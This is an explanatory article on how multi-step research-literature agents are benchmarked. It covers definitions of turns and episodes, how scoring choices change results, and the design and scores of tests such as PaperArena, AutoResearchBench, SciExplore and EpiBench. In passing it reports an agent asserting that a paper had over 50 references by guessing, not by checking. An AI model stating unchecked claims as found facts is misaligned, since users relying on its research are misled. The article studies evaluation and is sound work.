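# Testing language agents on multi-step research-literature tasks, and why accuracy per turn does not predict success on the whole task

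## What do agents do with research papers, and what counts as a step, a turn and an episode?

A language agent is a language model that calls software tools, such as a search engine or a PDF reader, in a loop until it gives an answer. Researchers have begun to give such agents parts of a literature review: finding the papers that bear on a question, reading their figures and tables, and combining numbers from several papers into a conclusion. Testers measure how well agents do this by chaining questions, so that a later question depends on what the agent found for an earlier one. An agent can answer most questions correctly and still get few whole chains right. The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on what the testers count and on how they define words such as "turn", which different groups use for different things.

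In an invented example, a student wants to compare two ways of training image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. The student has forgotten the title of the paper on the first method and remembers only that the method blacked out a checkerboard of squares in every training picture. The student asks an agent five questions, one after another.

| Turn | Question | Correct answer | Agent's answer |
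|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which method blacks out a checkerboard of squares in its training pictures? | Lattice | Lattice |
| 2 | What accuracy does the Lattice paper report after 100 passes through the training pictures? | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 3 | Which earlier method does that paper cite as its closest rival? | Mosaic | Mosaic |
| 4 | What accuracy does the Mosaic paper report after 100 passes? | 82.0% | 83.1% |
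| 5 | Which method is more accurate when both train for 100 passes? | Mosaic | Mosaic |

The agent makes one mistake, in turn 4, when it takes its number from the row for 300 training passes in the Mosaic paper's results table instead of the row for 100. More training usually helps, so the comparison is fair only if both methods train for the same number of passes.

### The loop

For the first question, the agent has only the hint. The model writes a short plan to search for the method the hint describes, then calls the search tool with a few keywords. The tool returns titles and snippets. The model picks a likely paper and calls the PDF reader, which returns the text. The abstract matches the hint, so the model answers "Lattice", and the loop stops until the next question arrives.

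This pattern of thinking, acting and reading the result comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Its agents answered questions from Wikipedia with three actions: search for a page, look up the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer. At each step *t*, the model receives a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which holds everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. *ReAct* added free text to the actions a model can pick. A written thought becomes part of the context, where the model can use it to choose its next action, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

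Agents for research papers follow the same pattern but use different tools. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a web search, a PDF reader, a tool that retrieves passages from a paper already on file, and one that extracts a single figure or table.

A **step** is one pass through the loop, usually one tool call and its result. Turn 1 in the example takes three steps: search, open the paper, answer. Turns 2 and 3 take two each, because the Lattice paper is already open. Turn 4 takes four, because the agent has to find the Mosaic paper, open it, extract its table and then answer. Turn 5 takes one. Hugging Face's *How do multi-step agents work?*, the guide to the software library that EpiBench's agent is built on, describes a step as some reasoning followed by an action. But one of the library's two agent types writes its actions as code, so a single step can include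 several tool calls.

A **turn** is one question put to the agent and the answer it gives, however many steps that takes. An **episode** is the whole series of questions and answers, which here has five turns and twelve steps.

Other sources use "turn" differently. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a turn is one round trip inside the loop, which is a step in the sense above, so the student's first question alone would take three turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses the word in both senses. A complete run of the agent is "a single logical turn" in a conversation, but the setting `max_turns` limits the number of passes through the loop. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) describes a literature-search agent that asks clarifying questions before it searches, and it counts exchanges with the user as turns. A limit of ten turns might therefore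 mean ten tool calls or ten questions, and readers have to check the set-up to find out which.

**Memory** is the record that the agent carries across steps and turns, separate from what the model learned in training. Dong and colleagues keep it for one episode, storing papers, figures, tables and other tool results in the order the agent accessed them. As Hugging Face explains, the software turns this record into a list of messages and sends it to the model again at each step. Turn 5 needs no tools because 81.4 and the mistaken 83.1 are both already in memory.

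A **step budget** is the largest number of steps the agent may use before the software stops it. Testers set it for each turn or for the whole episode. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps per question on one task and five on another, and Dong and colleagues allow ten per turn by default. *CypherTurn* (2026), a test in which agents query a database over a long conversation, pools the budget across turns in one of its set-ups. The agent gets, say, three actions times the number of turns, to use in any turn. A cap of three steps per turn would stop the student's agent in turn 4 just before it could answer, whereas a pool of fifteen would let it finish with three left.

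### One run, four marks

Suppose a tester has the complete record of one attempt at a task, which Anthropic calls the transcript, and wants to turn it into a score.

The obvious score for the episode is the share of turns with a correct answer, here four out of five, or 80%. *Turn accuracy* is this share pooled over all the episodes in a test.

A tester who cares only about the final result would score only the last answer. The agent answered Mosaic, which is correct, so the run scores 100%. Averaging this score over many episodes gives the *final-turn accuracy*.

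If every turn must be right, the same run scores zero. The share of episodes that pass is the *episode success rate*, which *CypherTurn* reports as Session Exact Match. Long chains are hard to pass because each turn adds another chance of error.

Partial credit is less settled. One could count only the correct answers before the first mistake, on the view that no later answer can be trusted. That gives the student three out of five, or 60%. *CirrusBench* (2026), a test of agents for cloud customer service, instead divides the number of subtasks the agent resolved by the number in the task, which again gives 80% for the student's run.

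For a single run, then, the CirrusBench rule and turn accuracy agree, but over several runs they can differ. If the agent gets two of ten turns right in a second episode, pooling all the turns gives 6 out of 15, or 40%. Scoring each episode first and then averaging gives (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%, because the short episode counts as much as the long one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, averages the second way. A reader comparing "average accuracy" across two tests needs to know which average each one uses.

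The 100% mark for the last answer deserves the most suspicion. The agent chose Mosaic because 83.1 is larger than 81.4, and the true figure, 82.0, happens to be larger too. If the Mosaic paper had reported 81.0 after 100 passes, the same misreading would have led the agent to choose the wrong winner.

### Right given the earlier answers, or right all the way

If the last question instead asked how many points the winner leads by, the agent would subtract 81.4 from 83.1 and answer 1.7, but the correct answer is 0.6. The subtraction is correct and the answer is wrong, so it is unclear whether turn 5 should count as correct.

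The last turn succeeded in a *local* sense, because the move was correct given the state the agent was in. It failed in a *cumulative* sense, which requires everything up to that point to be right. By that standard, the run fails from turn 4 onwards, whatever the last question is. Marking against an answer key, the usual practice, falls somewhere between, because an early error lowers a later mark only if it changes the later answer. The misreading changes the answer to "by how much?" but not the answer to "which method?"

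Papers use nearly the same name for these different quantities. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) has models keep a running sum, adding new numbers at each turn, and defines turn accuracy by whether the model correctly updates its own previous total. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7 and 5, and the model writes 12 instead of 11 after the second. If it then writes 17, the third turn counts as correct because 12 plus 5 is 17, although the true total is 16. A separate measure, task accuracy, requires the model to make no mistakes. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, use "turn-level accuracy" to mean the share of answers that a second language model, acting as judge, marks as correct. Xu and colleagues likewise compare each answer with a reference answer, so an agent that works faultlessly from a wrong earlier table gets no credit.

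Some measures apply to individual steps. *LUMINA* (2026) counts a step as accurate if the action was the best one available at that step. By that standard, eleven of the twelve steps (92%) in the student's original run are accurate, but the episode scores zero when every turn has to be right.

Local correctness is easy to check in a running sum, because the tester can redo the addition from the model's own previous total. It is much harder to check with research papers, where the tester would have to work out the right answer given a misread table and a half-remembered passage. Some testers avoid this problem by correcting the history before each turn. *CypherTurn* does this in one of its two set-ups, showing the model the correct results of all earlier turns before each new question. In the other, the model works from its own results. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes similar per-turn scoring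 on an established test of tool calling, where each turn starts from the correct state, so a mistake can neither affect a later turn nor be corrected in one. Under such a rule, the student's agent would see 82.0 before turn 5 and would presumably answer 0.6. The resulting score measures how well an agent performs when it is corrected after every answer.

People who mark mathematical solutions line by line have run into the same problem. If a solver gets *x* = 2 where it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still give a wrong result. *ProcessBench* (2024) avoids having to judge those later steps by asking only for the earliest error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) labels two kinds of error. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself, and an accumulation error is a valid step based on a false premise.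 The annotation rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, are stricter. A step that only restates an earlier error can pass, but one that uses the error to reach a conclusion fails, and the annotator records the original error as the cause. Under these rules, the answer of 1.7 points would fail, with the misread table recorded as the cause.

*Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (Dey, Kummara and Desarkar, 2022) scores a real conversation in several ways, showing how much the choice of measure can change the result. The software being tested keeps a running list of what a traveller wants. In the third of six turns it missed two details of a hotel, and they stayed missing from the list until the end. Comparing the whole list with the answer key at each turn gives 2 correct turns out of 6, or 33%. Judging only what each turn added gives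 4 out of 6, or 67%. A third measure checks thirty possible entries one by one, most of them empty, and gives 94%.

The answer key was also doubtful in one place. The traveller accepted a suggestion to visit a church and the software recorded it, but the key left it out. Under cumulative marking, an error like this in the key can cause every later turn to be marked wrong.

Dey and colleagues propose a compromise in which a turn that is locally correct but inherits an error gets a credit of 1 − *e*<sup>−*λx*</sup>, where *x* is the number of turns since the error and *λ* sets the leniency. At *λ* = 0 such a turn gets no credit, and as *λ* grows, the score approaches the local one. With *λ* = 0.5, their conversation scores 46%. The student's run, with the question about the margin, would get 0.39 for turn 5 and 68% overall, compared with 60% by the answer key and 80% by local marking. The formula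 penalizes old errors less than recent ones. That seems reasonable for a conversation that changes topic, but unsuitable for a literature review, where the final comparison may depend on a number the agent read at the beginning.

The right score for judging an agent's review depends on how the reader plans to use the review. A reader who will check every number against its source can use a local score, which gives a rough idea of how many corrections to expect. A reader who plans to copy the intermediate numbers into their own paper needs to know how often the entire chain is right, which high final-turn accuracy doesn't show. Reading the review closely may not reveal a mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early slip can persist in an agent's working state until the output is internally consistent but wrong. The student's review would be consistent in this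 way because 83.1 minus 81.4 is 1.7, and a reader would discover the mistake only by opening the Mosaic paper and finding the row for 100 passes.

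## How are tests built so that one paper is not enough?

An agent may well need only one paper to answer the student's last question, about which of two methods is more accurate. Researchers usually print their rivals' results beside their own, so the Lattice paper probably has a row for Mosaic in its results table, and an agent could read both numbers there without opening the Mosaic paper. A test made of such questions would measure how well agents read one table.

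Several recent tests are designed to prevent shortcuts like this. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one AI paper and a question about it, and many of the questions also require other papers, a web search or a calculation. In *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the agent must find a paper from a description that doesn't name it, or find every paper that meets a list of conditions. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has four types of task across more than ten sciences: tracing a fact through scientific databases, identifying a paper from a vague description, restoring the missing references in a paragraph, and filling in a comparison table from many papers. *AstaBench* (2025) contains eleven tests of research work, including some on finding papers, answering long questions and building literature-review tables. Building EpiBench, with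 its chained questions, meant solving the same design problems.

| Test | Need for several papers | Corpus | Scoring unit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperArena | 194 of 784 questions carry the label "cross-paper" | One supplied paper, the live web and a database of conference papers | One answer | 40 steps |
| AutoResearchBench, one target | Sometimes, when a clue comes from a cited paper | Frozen, over three million papers | The exact paper, or "none" | 30 steps |
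| AutoResearchBench, all that qualify | Always: 2 to 34 papers, about 9 on average | Same | Overlap between two lists | 30 steps |
| SciExplore | 32 of 103 tasks (references and tables) | Live web and scientific databases | An answer, a set of references, or table cells and rows | No shared limit reported |
| AstaBench, literature tasks | Yes for review tables, varies elsewhere | Scientific literature, through a standard interface | A list of papers, a long answer or a table | Cost reported with the score |

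### Choosing the papers

If a model was trained on the test papers, it can answer from memory, and the test measures recall. Wang and colleagues therefore used 14,435 open-access papers, all from 2025. This protection is temporary, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes those papers. Xiong and colleagues instead prefer obscure papers, with 10 to 100 citations, and Tang and colleagues favour obscure database entries.

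Running a model without search tools shows how well such precautions work. In results from around the end of 2025, Tang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 9 of 39 database tasks in SciExplore correctly (23%) without searching. OpenAI Deep Research, a product built for long searches, also got 9 right, after more than twenty searches per task. Evidently, a fair number of the questions could be answered from memory and good guessing despite their obscurity.

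A few fashionable topics dominate the literature, so choosing papers at random would make a model that knows those topics look better than it is. Wang and colleagues described each paper by twenty yes-or-no features, such as its field and method, and grouped similar papers. They picked 50 papers from the centres of the groups, then added 50 unusual ones, each time taking the paper that differed most from those already chosen.

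These 100 papers are a varied but small set. All 784 questions come from them, nearly eight per paper, so a PDF reader that garbles one paper could cause an agent to miss about eight questions.

### Drafting questions with models and rewriting them with experts

Writing hard questions about papers takes experts a long time, so Wang and colleagues had three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) draft 2,875 questions. They gave each model the text of a paper and a list of the tools that agents would have. They told it to write questions that take four to ten tool calls and that nobody could answer from the supplied PDF alone.

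Five PhD-level experts threw out draft questions that had answers in the abstract, had faulty logic or weren't supported by the paper. They rewrote the rest, because a model tends to write phrases like "According to Table 3...", which show the agent where to look. This left 784 questions, 27% of the drafts. For each one, the experts recorded the answer, an acceptable margin of error for numbers, the difficulty and the shortest workable sequence of tools. Three other experts then judged a random sample and agreed well with one another (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

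Two of the models that drafted questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were later tested on them, and Gemini scored highest. A model may score higher on questions like those it writes. The experts' rewriting should have reduced any such advantage, but only comparing the models' scores on the questions each one drafted could show whether any advantage remained.

Xiong and colleagues used models in the opposite way for their single-target questions, discarding any that the models could solve. GPT-5.4 first turned each question into several search queries, and the team dropped the question if those queries returned the target paper directly. Next, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tried to solve each remaining question with many searches, and a single success disqualified it. Finally, a person had ten minutes to find the paper with the same search tools, and the team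 dropped the question if that person succeeded.

Low scores are therefore partly due to the test's design. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the right paper for 9.39% of the questions, but this does not estimate how often it would succeed at an ordinary literature search. The filter also distorts the ranking, because it removed questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had solved but kept those that only Opus could solve. Sonnet scored 6.96% and Gemini 2.75% on questions they had already failed once.

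An agent's success on these questions depends partly on luck, so it varies from run to run. The AutoResearchBench Team reports on its project page that Kimi K2.5 found the target on 6.0% of questions in a single run, but on 24.2% when a success in any of sixteen runs counted. The larger figure is an upper bound on what a user would get from sixteen runs, because the user would still have to know which answer was right.

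Tang and colleagues had experts write every task rather than use model drafts, which limited the number of tasks. SciExplore has only 14 missing-reference tasks, so one task can change the score on them by up to seven percentage points.

### Hiding titles and identifiers

An agent that knows a paper's title can find the paper with one search. Xiong and colleagues therefore take clues from minor details in the full text, such as a step in a proof or a figure in an appendix, and rewrite them so that keywords no longer match. In one question, they describe an object only as a "reference shape whose sides are each exactly one standard unit long".

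They then prune the clues until the target is the only paper in the collection that fits them all, and removing any one clue would let in at least one other paper. This second requirement excludes spare clues that could give the target away. One rejected draft described a paper on training models to search, named the datasets, and dated the paper to about 13 months after another well-known one. A strong model solved it, and so did a person within ten minutes.

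Hiding too much makes a question ambiguous, so an agent can lose marks for a correct answer. One of Tang and colleagues' tasks concerns a paper that developed a "coupling method", appeared after 2015, has more than 50 references and shows five spectra in its sixth figure. The agent must name the first author. Only the first clue helps much with searching, and the others serve to confirm a candidate. It would be very hard to prove that no other paper in chemistry or physics matches all four. The team asked models with search tools to propose alternative answers and dropped any task where an alternative fitted, but this catches only the alternatives that the models found.

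The tests also become less realistic. People do remember things like the student's checkerboard of black squares, but hardly anyone remembers how many references a paper had.

Some agents stop searching too early, a weakness that vague clues expose and a title would conceal. Tang and colleagues asked one agent for mutations in the gene RNLS that studies had linked to amyloid deposits in the brain, and for how common each mutation is among the Amish. The agent tried two similar searches, found no direct match and answered that no such evidence existed. It could have looked up the brain measurement in a catalogue of genetic studies and then filtered by gene.

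GPT-5.1 with search averaged fewer than two searches per task, while OpenAI Deep Research averaged more than twenty. On restoring missing references, they scored 20.85% and 59.91%, respectively. The two products differ in other ways, so the extra searching can't explain the whole difference in scores. Persistent searching can also go wrong. On the coupling-method task, an agent settled on a plausible paper and asserted that it had over 50 references, reasoning that this was typical for the journal.

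### Making every paper necessary

Researchers ran into the one-table shortcut years ago in tests on Wikipedia. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) was meant to require "multi-hop" reasoning, which means combining facts from at least two passages. Crowd workers saw two related passages and wrote a question that needed both. In one version of the test, a model received those two passages mixed with eight irrelevant ones.

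A question like "In which city was the inventor of Lattice born?" is meant to require two hops, first from Lattice to its inventor, say Dana Reyes, and then from Reyes to a birthplace. But if only one of the ten passages mentions anyone's place of birth, a model can pick the city from that passage in one hop, without learning who invented Lattice.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues measured how common this was. They trained a model that read each passage separately, so it could not combine information from two passages. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67, close to that of the best multi-hop systems of the time. When they withheld some of the necessary passages from human readers, the readers still answered more than 80% of the questions.

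MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), is designed to keep models from skipping a step. Its builders start with two simple questions, such as "Who invented Lattice?" and "In which city was Dana Reyes born?", where the answer to the first appears in the second. Before joining them, they blank out the name and check whether a model can still answer "In which city was ___ born?" If it can, the first question isn't needed, and they discard the pair. They also choose irrelevant passages that match the blanked-out question, so that the model sees several birthplaces and needs the first answer to pick the right one. A model that reads passages one at a time scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the older tests.

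Applied to research papers, MuSiQue's check would mean hiding one paper and seeing whether agents still answer correctly. Wang and colleagues rely on the wording of the question instead. One template in their drafting instructions asks for the difference between a competing method's score as reported in the supplied paper and the original score, which the agent must look up in that method's own paper. Copying a number from one table is therefore not enough, because it gives the agent only one of the two scores it needs.

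However, only a quarter of PaperArena's questions are labeled cross-paper, and they were not the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a single agent, answered 40.61% of them correctly, compared with 36.10% overall. Three of the other four models with published breakdowns also did better on cross-paper questions than on the whole test. Each question has only one label, so some "multi-step" questions may also need a second paper. Still, the need to open another paper is not the main reason overall scores are low.

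Xiong and colleagues' pruning rule makes every clue necessary, but all the clues may come from the same paper. Their other type of task, collecting all the papers that qualify, requires several papers, but the agent can judge each one separately and never has to combine information from them. An agent could do well on both types of task and still be unable to compare Lattice with Mosaic.

Tang and colleagues build their database tasks backwards from a target, replacing each name with a description that may itself depend on another description, so that the agent should have to resolve them one by one. In one example, the clues lead from a chemical compound through a biochemical pathway in the Colorado blue columbine to a reaction that uses deoxycytidine, and the agent has to find the length of the mouse protein that catalyses this reaction. The reaction alone is enough to identify the protein,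 so the model didn't need the compound or the columbine. In the published trace, it recognised the enzyme as deoxycytidine kinase and then only had to confirm the length of the mouse version, 260 amino acids.

This habit of guessing first and checking afterwards may explain why the agents' accuracy did not fall steadily as the intended number of hops rose from two to six, while human accuracy fell from 67% to 25%. The hop count describes the route the task's builder had in mind, and an agent may take another. The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, solved five of the eight five-hop tasks, while people solved three. There were only four to ten tasks at each length, so the individual percentages are unreliable.

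Another safeguard is to include questions that have no answer. Trivedi and colleagues made some by removing a necessary passage. Xiong and colleagues changed one essential clue in 60 of their 600 single-target questions so that no paper would fit. An agent that always names the nearest match gets these wrong. But their accuracy formula gives full marks for correctly answering "none", so a program that answered "none" to everything would score 10%, higher than the best model's 9.39%.

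### The live web or a frozen collection

An agent tested on the live web works under the conditions its users face, but the test changes from week to week. New papers appear that also satisfy a question, pages disappear, and search engines reorder their results. The test's answers may also be online, where the agent could find them.

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked seven research agents to find the papers that experts had cited in 72 surveys of language-model research. In 119 of 504 runs, the agent found the survey itself, whose reference list is the answer key. The survey doesn't count as a correct result, but an agent could have copied from its list. If any did, they copied little, since the best agent found only 20.92% of the papers.

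Xiong and colleagues use a frozen collection of more than three million papers, which makes it feasible to compile a nearly complete answer key for the questions that ask for every qualifying paper. Models wrote about ten search queries per question and retrieved 31,734 candidate papers. After abstract screening, three models read the full text of 20,251 papers and voted on whether each met all the conditions, and 4,887 passed. Human experts then audited a sample. To test the key, the team later checked papers that agents had submitted but the key lacked, and 96% failed at least one condition. The remaining 4% were presumably correct answers for which the agents had lost marks.

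The same team ran four models with both kinds of search to measure how much the choice of corpus matters. Average accuracy at finding a single target was 5.42% with the frozen collection's search tool and 3.97% with web search. On the collecting task, the averages were about 7.9% and 5.1%. The models and the rest of the software stayed the same, so a gap of this size between two published scores may come from the search tool.

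The usefulness of a frozen collection depends on how much of it the agent can read. Xiong and colleagues gave their agents one tool, search. For each hit, the agent saw a short summary that another model had written from the beginning of the paper's text, although the clues often came from appendices and figure captions. Agents that can't open those parts will struggle to confirm the clues, which probably accounts for some of the low scores.

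Two of three complete research products with their own tools did better. On a random sample of 50 single-target questions, GPT Deep Research found 11 papers (22%), Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's AI Studio found 7, and alphaXiv found none. Because the sample is small, the 22% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

*AstaBench* addresses the same problem by giving every agent a standard interface to its tests, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent is better or just better connected to them. It also reports the cost of each run in a form that doesn't change over time, so a later run doesn't look cheaper just because model prices have fallen. Cost matters when agents can raise their accuracy through repeated attempts, because an agent might gain two points only by spending ten times as much.

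### Recording a reference tool path

Scoring only the final answer can't distinguish an agent that went straight to the right table from one that took unnecessary steps to reach it. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each run with the shortest workable sequence of tools that their experts recorded. For example, an agent needs six calls to check a copied score against the original paper: read the supplied PDF, extract its table, look up the citation, read the cited PDF, extract its table, and subtract one score from the other.

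They define efficiency as the share of an agent's calls that are also on the reference path. An agent that makes twelve calls, including all six on the reference path, scores 50%. The best agent in their study, a team of models running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 45.39% with 8.58 calls per question. Human experts averaged 75.48% with 6.52. Most of the waste came from two general-purpose tools. When Gemini worked alone, it ran code more than five times as often as the reference paths required and searched the web more than twice as often, but opened PDFs about as often as necessary.

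The efficiency measure ignores necessary calls that the agent left out. In the six-call example, an agent that reads the first PDF and then guesses scores 100%, because its only call was on the reference path. An agent can therefore score high on efficiency and still answer poorly. Working as single agents, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on efficiency (36.85% against 35.26%) but answered fewer questions correctly (23.47% against 30.61%). The measure can also penalize an agent for taking a sensible route other than the recorded one.

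Wang and colleagues also used the reference paths in an experiment, giving a single agent the minimal sequence of tools before it began each question. The agent did better than both the same agent without help and the team version, in which a manager model plans and delegates to workers. Choosing tools badly therefore hurts agents' performance considerably. But even with the path, the agent wasted a larger share of its calls as the paths got longer. Knowing which tool comes next doesn't guarantee the right input, and agents made mistakes such as running code with an undefined variable. Faults in the tools, such as lost connections, accounted for less than 15% of failures.

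Some of the improvement may have had little to do with planning. An agent given a path with two PDF-reading steps learns that it needs a second paper, and the question was partly meant to test whether the agent could work that out itself.

### Marking answers with a model judge

Exact matching is too strict for most answers from papers. If the key has 81.4% and the agent writes "about 81%", a marker has to decide whether that is close enough, and an explanation can't be checked against a fixed string. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark every answer right or wrong, based on both the conclusion and the reasoning behind it. This could inflate the scores if GPT-4o marked too leniently, or lower them if it penalised style.

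They checked it against human markers on 200 questions. The two agreed on 98.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 98.0% of the human experts' answers, a difference of one answer. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, the figures are further apart, at 0.97 and 0.93. The formula is

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. The experts got 83.5% right, so two markers who handed out ticks at random at that rate would already agree 0.835² + 0.165² = 72% of the time. For Gemini, with far fewer correct answers, the figure is about 53%, so the same raw agreement counts for more. Either way the judge is reliable here, though a mistake in the answer key would mislead the judge and the human marker alike. Nor does a tick prove that the agent found the right evidence.

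Tasks that ask for a list of papers need a different kind of score. Xiong and colleagues divide the number of papers that appear in both the agent's list and the answer key by the number that appear in either. If nine papers qualify and the agent submits twelve, four of them correct, the score is 4 / (9 + 12 − 4), or 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in April 2026, at 9.31%. Padding the list lowers the score sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 34% of the qualifying papers, about twice Gemini's share, but only 6% of the papers it submitted were correct, and it scored 5.83%.

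For SciExplore's comparison tables, Tang and colleagues had a model judge every cell, then calculated the share of correct cells and the share of rows with no mistakes. OpenAI Deep Research did best on both measures, with 30.14% of cells and 18.59% of rows correct. Readers who want to compare methods need whole rows, and the gap between the two scores is the same kind of gap as the one between turn accuracy and episode success.

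The same system scored highest on references (59.91%), while Gemini Deep Research led on identifying papers (56.25%) and Tongyi DeepResearch on databases (43.59%). These per-task figures are safer to use than the overall score of 49.39% reported for OpenAI's system, because applying the stated weights (0.2 for each of the two easier task types and 0.3 for each of the harder ones) to that system's results gives 40.4%.

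### Measuring human experts

A human score is needed to tell a hard test from a broken one. If experts also get 40%, the questions may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave 200 of the 784 questions to three computer-science PhD candidates who had not helped write them. The candidates had 16 hours over two days and could use web search, Python and GPT-4o.

The experts answered 83.5% of their 200 questions correctly. The best agent, the team running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.78% of the full set correctly. On hard questions, the agent got 46 of 249 right (18.47%), while the experts' results work out to 48 of 63 (about 76%). The comparison is reasonably fair because the 200 questions have nearly the same mix of easy, medium and hard as the full set. The experts worked in their own field and had an AI model to help them read, so 83.5% is a score for assisted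 specialists. It does show that a competent person can find the answers to most of the questions.

SciExplore's human scores are much lower. Across all hop counts, people answered 20 of 39 database tasks correctly (51%), only three more than Tongyi DeepResearch. Tang and colleagues had kept only questions that annotators could not solve in ten minutes with a search engine, so the low human scores are partly a result of how the questions were selected. Xiong and colleagues' ten-minute filter has the same effect on their single-target questions, because a question was kept only if the person checking it had failed to solve it. A human score under those conditions would be a poor guide to how well an expert would do with a whole afternoon.

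When a task has no single right answer, experts may disagree. In part of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave models the papers cited in a survey and asked them to sort the papers into categories, as the original survey had. They scored agreement between groupings on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. On ten surveys, models scored 35.76% against the published grouping. Two human annotators doing the same job scored only 22.92% against each other, so the models' low score does not necessarily mean they failed.

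### Scores from newer models

All these scores depend on the models tested. PaperArena's scores come from models released between October 2024 and July 2025, and SciExplore's newest systems date from November and December 2025. AutoResearchBench's scores are from April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models available by December 2026 may score higher.

TaxoBench tested the most recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, but it gave them the papers and only asked them to organise them. Claude Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort matched the experts' grouping best, with a score of 34.92%, which was 3.68 points above the best score from the previous generation of models. None of the 70 standard runs produced categories nested as deeply as the experts', which averaged 4.86 levels.

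Zhang and colleagues repeated the paper-finding part of their test with three more recent research agents. The best agent found 25.14% of the papers that the experts had cited, up from 20.92%. The agents improved mainly by submitting longer lists, which contained a larger share of wrong papers.

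## What did EpiBench test, and how did agents score?

Unlike most of these other tests, EpiBench chains its questions. Dong and colleagues published it in April 2026. It has 102 episodes based on a pool of 485 machine-learning papers. Most episodes have four to six turns, and five is the most common length.

Some episodes open with a paper's title, so the agent only has to fetch the paper and read it. Others open with a bibliographic clue, such as an author and a conference, or with a vague description, like the student's memory of blacked-out squares. To answer the questions, the agent has to find papers that meet several conditions, compare methods across papers, or gather numbers from several figures and tables.

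The student's five questions would fit well in EpiBench. The main difference is that an EpiBench agent has to answer the last question without any tools, using only what it has already collected.

### Drafting and rewriting the episodes

GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts, and five annotators with PhDs in computer science revised them. The annotators left 8% of the finished episodes unchanged and made only light edits to another 6%, such as changing the wording or correcting an answer. They wrote a new last question for 27%, rewrote every question in 33%, and rebuilt the remaining 26% from scratch, including the choice of papers.

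They changed the hard episodes most, substantially rewriting or rebuilding 94% of them. That leaves about four hard episodes close to GPT-5.2's draft, compared with about ten easy ones, more than a quarter of the easy set.

The annotators also checked that the last question depends on figures and tables from earlier turns, and that every required paper contributes to the answer. Dong and colleagues relied on expert judgement for this, without an automatic check like MuSiQue's, and experts can miss a shortcut that a model would find.

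### Tools, memory and the last turn

The agent can use web search, a PDF reader, a passage finder and a content extractor, which returns a single figure or table with its caption and surrounding text.

The instructions tell the agent to check its memory of the episode before searching again, and to answer from the papers instead of from what it learned in training. The agent may extract only one image per response, because each image goes straight into the model's context. An agent that uses up its ten steps in a turn gets one last chance to answer.

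Because the tools are switched off for the last turn, success there depends on how the agent worked earlier as well as whether its answers were right. Suppose the question in turn 4 is how accurate Mosaic is after 100 passes, and the agent finds "82.0%" in a sentence of the paper without extracting the figure that plots accuracy against passes. Its answer is correct, but if the last question is where the curves for Lattice and Mosaic cross, the agent doesn't have the figure it needs to answer.

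A person in that position would reopen the paper, so the rule makes the test less like real research. But it does isolate the ability to retain evidence and use it later, which the other tests mostly don't test. When Dong and colleagues let agents use tools in the last turn, scores rose substantially.

### The scores

Dong and colleagues ran eight models through the same agent program. GPT-5.2 marked each answer right or wrong, and an episode counted as a success only if every answer in it was right. The figures below are percentages.

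| Model | Hard: episode success | Hard: last turn | Hard: earlier turns | Easy: episode success | All: episode success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.23 | 49.23 | 86.46 | 58.33 | 39.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.15 | 49.23 | 79.51 | 52.94 | 35.35 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21.54 | 50.77 | 74.65 | 29.73 | 24.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 8.16 | 51.02 | 49.77 | 16.98 | 12.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.69 | 46.15 | 57.29 | 27.03 | 14.71 |
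| Grok 4.1 | 6.35 | 39.68 | 51.07 | 15.38 | 9.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 3.23 | 43.55 | 43.84 | 30.00 | 13.73 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.00 | 30.77 | 29.17 | 8.11 | 2.94 |
| PhD experts | 81.36 | 94.42 | 95.79 | 91.43 | 85.11 |

The EpiBench result most likely to be quoted is the leading model's 29.23% on the hard episodes. Dong and colleagues call this figure "accuracy", but it is an episode success rate. Across all turns, GPT-5.2 answered about 80% of the hard questions correctly, the same share as the student's agent, which misread one table.

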